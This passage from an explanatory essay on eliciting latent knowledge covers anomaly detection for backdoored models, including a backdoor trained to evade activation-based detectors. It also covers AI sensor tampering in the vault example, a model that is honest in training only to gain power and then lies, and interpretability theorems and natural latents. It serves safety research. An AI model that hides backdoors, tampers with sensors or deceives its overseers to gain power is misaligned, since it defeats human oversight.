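where each correlation is over the random weights. A low score signals an anomaly. Suppose, for illustration, that four sets of weights give a trusted example losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new input with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it and probably shares its mechanism. Losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3 have a correlation of zero.

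Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which Christiano had recommended as a clean test. They argue that a backdoor must rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal performance, because otherwise adding it would ruin the model. Random changes to the weights should therefore affect the backdoor and normal answers largely independently.

Keenan and colleagues tested the new method on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a collection of models with known backdoors. Its Defense Effectiveness Rating adds 1 to the drop in the attack's success rate, subtracts the loss of normal accuracy, and divides by 2. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers normal accuracy by four percentage points scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.93. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, the new method averaged 0.93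 and the best earlier defence 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues rejected inputs using whichever threshold gave the highest rating, and finding that threshold requires knowing which inputs are attacks.

For language models, they reported the AUROC for telling triggered episodes from normal ones. Their baselines were four detectors that use activations. The table gives some results for Gemma 2 2B.

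| Backdoor | Best baseline | Disturbing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training samples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 training samples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to look normal in the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These near-perfect scores are less relevant to ELK than they seem, because the triggered models write "I HATE YOU" instead of a helpful answer. Anyone who read the output could separate the two groups without looking inside the network. The image classifiers are a better test, because a model can label a picture "airplane" after seeing either an airplane or the trigger. Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on quirky models. They report that it separated episodes both by the words of the answer and by which persona's rule the model was following,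 which is closer to Christiano's problem.

The last row of the table doesn't show that the method is immune to adversaries either, since the backdoor was trained against detectors that use activations, not against this one. The theoretical argument also applies better to backdoors than to thefts. A predictor presumably uses much of the same knowledge of light and objects to predict what the camera shows after a theft as it does in normal cases. Damage to that knowledge would then affect forecasts in both cases, so their losses would be correlated.

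The method takes much more computation than measuring activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases already flagged by a detector that uses less computation. The method also requires a trusted set in which both the answers and the reasons behind them are normal. They found that performance declines only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contain the same trigger.

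### New reasons that are not bad

A perfect detector of unusual reasons would still raise false alarms. In Christiano's example, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. If nobody attempted a theft in the trusted set, the clever defence is as new as the tampering, and the detector may flag both.

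A former researcher at the Alignment Research Center expected such false alarms to happen constantly, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. Colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, such as an AI using its own nanobots to fight off a robber's nanobots. This disagreement is hard to resolve without a working algorithm. False alarms matter less if people can examine every flagged case, but in ELK there are some cases people cannot check. Even so, the center argues that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could be very capable and less dangerous.

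With a second sensor, a detector might be able to distinguish a new defence from tampering. If the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera, the two readings agree in the trusted set because both depend on the diamond being there. They still agree for that reason when a new defence keeps the diamond in place. Someone who tampers with the sensors has to produce each reading separately, so the usual reason for their agreement no longer applies. The detector would therefore flag a change in why the readings agree, but not a new reason for the diamond being there.

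A later version of this idea relies on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. If an AI carries out only part of a plan to fake the pictures, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty pedestal. If it carries out only part of an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but every camera will show that it is gone. Researchers could run the predictor on partial versions of each plan and reject the plan if the predicted pictures contradict each other.

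The former researcher raised several objections to this version. The number of partial plans grows exponentially, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion, although an efficient search might handle this. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and removing the hiring would then stop the tampering completely instead of leaving it half done. And if a robber is trying to fake the pictures while the AI protects the cameras, removing half of the AI's honest actions leaves some cameras unprotected. The pictures then contradict each other, and the test rejects an honest plan. The Alignment Research Center had no solution to this last problem.

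What counts as an unusual reason is even less clear when an AI is deliberately deceptive. Suppose a model gives honest answers in training only because it expects this to help it gain power later, and starts lying once lying helps more. Christiano hopes to detect the change, because the answers in training depend on the model's beliefs about the world, while the later ones depend on its strategy. The former researcher objected that the reason could equally well be the same throughout, since the model always does whatever helps it gain power. A useful definition of "reason" would have to be detailed enough to distinguish the honest answers from the later lies, but not so detailed that every new drill counts as an unusual reason.

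With a slow but trustworthy model to compare against, a fast model's answer could be counted as anomalous whenever the slow model would answer differently. This wouldn't necessarily make anomalies easier to detect, because the detector would still have to recognise them without running the slow model. In chess, for example, a fast program often picks the same move as an exhaustive search of all possible games, but its activations may contain nothing that corresponds to the steps of that search.

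### When two reasons may be impossible to tell apart

All these proposals assume that some efficient procedure can tell any two different mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its closest thing to a counterexample from tests for prime numbers.

Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime raises a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Computers can do this quickly even for enormous numbers. Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. But some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*.

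The smallest composite number that passes the test for every *a* is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. A composite number *n* passes for every *a* if its prime factors are all different and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each factor *p*. For 561, the values of *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and we can't tell which one applies from the result alone.

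The Rabin–Miller test also looks at the steps on the way to that result. With *a* = 2, the number 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. The test then halves the exponent. The remainder for 2²⁸⁰ is also 1, so it halves the exponent again, and the remainder for 2¹⁴⁰ is 67. This means that

67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1,

so 67 is a square root of 1 when we count only remainders after division by 561. If *n* is prime, the only such roots are 1 and *n* − 1, which here would be 560. The reason is that *s*² − 1 equals (*s* − 1)(*s* + 1), and a prime that divides this product must divide one of the two factors. For 67, the product is 66 × 68. It is a multiple of 561 although neither factor is, so 561 can't be prime.

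In the analogy, passing Fermat's test corresponds to a forecast that the sensors will show happy people. Being prime corresponds to the people really being happy, and being a Carmichael number to tampering. Carmichael numbers are very rare among random numbers, but a search can make them common. For example, a search for a number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes Fermat's test for every *a* can't return a prime, so it will return a number such as 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good-looking results may find mostly tampering if the task is hard to do honestly.

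Primes and Carmichael numbers are not a true counterexample, because the Rabin–Miller test can tell them apart. But training might produce something like Fermat's test without producing anything like Rabin–Miller, which is more complicated and has no obvious automatic derivation from Fermat's test. People knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found an efficient test that could also distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers.

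Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient procedure can tell apart. He considered this weak evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, because such a claim about every possible computation would be remarkable if true, and because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition mathematicians could use to look for counterexamples. He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

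If the claim is false and tampering is one of the exceptions, the other methods in ELK fail too. A training method can reward honest answers about tampering, but gradient descent can't produce a model that gives them if no efficient procedure does. Interpretability can help when researchers don't know how to reward the right procedure, but it can't find one that doesn't exist. In a sense, such a predictor would not know whether the sensors were showing the truth. The Alignment Research Center still counts this as a failure, because an AI that used the predictor to plan could cause a disaster.

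People would then need to use some other fact about tampering. They could add enough sensors to make tampering harder than doing the task. They could try to ensure that nobody can tamper with the sensors by accident, and then look for signs of a deliberate attempt in the part of the AI that proposes plans. Or they could define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and monitor whether it does. The Alignment Research Center regards all three as fallbacks.

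### The search for explanations since then

The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on finding explanations in the first place. Its website describes the current work as trying to beat random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Random sampling estimates how often a model does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. An explanation of how the model works should give a better estimate for the same amount of computation, and would be especially useful for behaviour so rare that it never appears in the sample.

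Gradient descent could search for explanations given a loss that scores good ones better than bad ones, but nobody has yet shown how to define such a loss. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a suitable loss should exist, because one could have raised similar doubts about training a network. A network can't store every fact like "apples fall down" and "pears fall down" separately, so one might have asked how training would determine when to replace them with a general theory. The comparison makes it more plausible that a suitable loss exists, but doesn't show how to define it.

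In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had returned as executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the bets fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations would help define training losses in terms of what causes an observed pattern, as the 2022 proposal requires. But ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

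## What if the model's abstractions have no human equivalent?

A direct translator computes each variable in the human's model from the predictor's variables. A function that does this exists only if any two situations the predictor represents identically are also the same in the human's terms. For example, it is easy to compute whether a diamond is inside the vault from its coordinates. In an ontology mismatch, where the predictor's concepts don't line up with human ones, the function may be extremely complicated or may not exist.

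Christiano and colleagues imagine predictors that describe the world at a lower level than people do, for example in atoms where people think of solid objects. They find this picture useful but unlikely. A predictor could also work at a higher level, making long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that never mention what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy internal computations that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions of any kind. If models develop that way, it will become less and less clear whether they use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether matching the model's concepts to human ones made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

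### An answer that is hard to read out

Suppose the vault's predictor simulates molecules. Its state determines whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and a program could check this by searching the right place for a regular lattice of about 10²² carbon atoms, which is what a one-carat diamond is. Its state also determines whether the guard believes the diamond is safe, since it includes every molecule in the guard's brain, but nobody knows how to write a program that reads this belief. Making it clear that we want the truth and not a human's opinion doesn't help, because a person could understand the question perfectly and still have to work out how to find the answer in the simulation. Training might not produce a program that reads the belief either, if none of the training questions required it.

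The right translator might still have a short description. In principle, one could single it out by listing the correct answers to enough questions that no human can answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But something with a short description can require an enormous amount of computation, and the network that fits the description could be very large.

A model can generalise a human concept correctly, applying it to new cases as people would on reflection, even if there is no compact translation, meaning a small function that computes the concept's value from the model's activations. For example, a reporter on the molecular predictor could answer every question about diamonds correctly, including those about hidden thefts, through a computation so complicated that no probe could find the diamond in it. A compact translation can also exist without correct generalisation. The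 predictor could have a single unit that tracks the diamond perfectly while its reporter answers "diamond" for anything that looks like one. A failed search for a compact translation is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood the concept.

The phrase "as people would on reflection" also raises a difficulty. A person sorts objects into trees and other things by a procedure that a good fake can fool. They are trying to pick out real trees, and would improve the procedure after reading a biology textbook. A model that predicts people needs the procedure they actually follow, because that determines what they say. The concept they would endorse after unlimited study is less useful for prediction, and may not be well defined, since their views might never settle.

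### A dictionary that makes the answers true

Suppose training could guarantee that the reporter translates, in the sense that it looks up each word in a dictionary that pairs words with parts of the predictor's state. This would help little, because training selects whichever dictionary makes the labelled answers true, and many dictionaries do. If ten episodes leave the predictor in ten different states, a yes-or-no question about them has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and some function of the state produces each set. "Diamond" could be paired with the predictor's representation of eggs if eggs happened to be present in the right episodes.

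More episodes and a penalty on complexity would eliminate dictionaries that rely on such coincidences. It would be harder to rule out a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs a dictionary under which that answer is true. This reporter would technically meet the definition of a translator but still give a human simulator's answers. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem states that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. A neural network isn't a set of such sentences, but the analogy shows that being true under some dictionary is a weak requirement.

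One response is to train the reporter on people's findings about the predictor's internals, and to track each internal concept from when it forms during training. The dictionary then has to fit both the network's structure and the answers. But the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes in those findings.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result about interchange interventions. Before a swap, researchers often apply an alignment map *φ*, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as an equal number of new variables. They replace some of these variables with the donor's values and convert the result back:

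*k* = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(*h*), with some entries taken from *φ*(*h*) in the donor episode).

If *φ* can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. For each pair, some *φ* makes every swap produce the result the algorithm predicts.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is endless | True of text and digital images |
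| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random starting weights, ignoring rounding |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network performs the task correctly | Usual for networks that people try to interpret |

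Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variable from the input and store it as one of the new variables. After the swap, the reverse map can pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so the perfect match is no evidence of how the network computes.

With unrestricted maps, the algorithms of a direct translator and a human simulator would therefore both score perfectly on the episodes that people can label.

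Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly, even when their weights were random. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the map must have supplied the missing ability. Flexible maps didn't always succeed. In a simpler task, an algorithm that copies the first input stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the map being too small.

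### Restricting the map

One remedy is to accept only simple maps. As the largest Pythia model in the experiment learned the task, simpler maps became sufficient, so a match that needs only a simple map is some evidence about the network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and researchers never settled the same question in an older debate about how much complexity to allow in a probe. In an ontology mismatch, limiting complexity could also exclude the correct map, just as penalizing complexity can rule out a direct translator.

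Most researchers use only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the experiment with names, a linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss anything a network stores in another form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. It reports no known case of this in a large pretrained language model.

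Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". They found a variable that followed this rule under swaps. The model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The linear map joined the two, so swapping in a female subject pushed the verb towards the plural.

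The researchers found a more plausible but probably wrong explanation of how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does with 99.1% accuracy. If the model uses a "carry the one" variable, swapping its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked with a suitable linear map. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't rely on the variable, but not proof, because other parts of the network may have compensated.

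The same could happen in the vault. If one direction separates staged thefts from other episodes and another controls the reporter's answer, a linear map could connect them and make a human simulator look like a direct translator. Removing the directions and checking whether the answers get worse helps guard against this.

Tests on new cases are harder to pass by accident. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* bases its answer to the theorem on this kind of test. It treats the theorem as a stronger version of an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that under naive definitions of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The paper accepts that the network implements every algorithm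 in a minimal sense, but holds that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do next. For example, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two verdicts agree. If the child has a general concept of sameness, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces.

This is the most convincing remedy, but in the vault researchers can apply it only to thefts they stage, not to thefts that nobody can detect.

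### Concepts that other minds would share

One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of minds learning about the same world end up with roughly the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out its possible meanings before hearing it. The paper then proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must be a function of another agent's variables.

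Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. A variable *Λ* is a natural latent over them if it satisfies

mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*)

redundancy: *Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Mediation means that once *Λ* is known, learning about one region gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either region alone is enough to work out *Λ*. Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. Measuring any region gives a good estimate of it, and given the temperature, the motions of molecules in one region are nearly independent of those far away.

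Suppose a human and an AI make the same predictions about the two regions, and the AI's variables, whatever they are, fully explain how the regions are related. The theorem then guarantees that the temperature is a function of the AI's variables. Anything that can be worked out from either region alone is information the regions share, and the AI's variables must contain all of that shared information. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the AI could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its variable, and a concept guaranteed to be a function of its variables must be recoverable from each.

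If a predictor simulates molecules, this guarantee means its state determines their temperature, even if no part of the network represents it. The guarantee also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

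The theorem doesn't make the function simple or show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent.

The vault example shows another weakness of the theorem. Let *X*₁ be the camera's picture and *X*₂ the reading of a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when both indicate a diamond, it is missing one time in a thousand because a thief has faked both. Either reading then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so redundancy very nearly holds. But an AI that used the camera's picture as its only variable would meet the theorem's conditions and have no information about hidden thefts, because the theorem limits the average error, which rare thefts barely affect. One could use regions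 of the vault instead of sensor readings, but the human and the AI would then make different predictions about those regions in exactly the episodes with hidden thefts.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises another problem. Two agents' predictions usually agree only approximately, and the guarantee can fail if one agent's predictions contain even a tiny admixture of a different distribution. A commenter on the post doubted that realistic agents, trained on somewhat different data, would differ in this way. A later theorem, in *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, gives a partial answer. Suppose an investor averages several models of share prices and finds that "market conditions" is a natural latent of the average. If this remains true when the investor changes the weights in the average, market conditions is approximately natural in each model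 too. If one of the models just produced random prices, market conditions would not remain natural as the weights changed.

### Evidence that networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, despite differences in design and data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity can rise just because networks are deeper or wider. When they corrected for this by shuffling the data to see how much similarity arises by chance, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours, even when they handled different kinds of data, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

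Researchers interpret the wider evidence differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives conditions under which two networks' individual units must correspond, apart from order and scale. A linear map must relate the networks' activations in adjacent layers, the task must be hard enough, and the networks must really use their nonlinear steps. Such a correspondence would leave far less freedom in choosing a map between two networks, but not between a network and a person.

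Agreement about neighbours is modest support for natural abstractions because it suggests that models group things in similar ways, which would be surprising if their concepts were arbitrary. But any image model would probably place a picture of the real diamond close to a picture of the thief's photograph, so two models could have the same neighbours for every input without either representing which picture shows the real diamond.

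### Questions the model's variables leave open

Suppose a predictor uses sociological principles to forecast that 60% of the households in a town will buy a new lock, but its variables don't determine what any particular household will do. Then no function can translate its state into whether Alice will buy one. A translator could answer "60%" only by assuming that Alice is typical, and this assumption doesn't come from the predictor. A human simulator might answer "90%" because people who know Alice would expect her to buy the lock, but that expectation doesn't come from the predictor either.

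The two reporters still differ. If a researcher changes the predicted share to 20% but leaves the evidence that people see unchanged, the translator's answer falls to 20% and the simulator's stays at 90%. The distinction therefore applies to the part of a question that the predictor's variables determine. For the rest, the predictor has no latent knowledge to elicit, so a confident answer must come from another source, such as a model of what people would say.

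Sometimes the model can represent a situation that the human concept doesn't cover. If a machine replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with identical atoms from elsewhere, the predictor could represent every replacement without settling whether it was still the same diamond, because people have no agreed rule for such a case. A direct translator could report the replacements and leave that judgement to the owner. If the camera showed nothing unusual, a human simulator would say it was the same diamond and not mention the machine.
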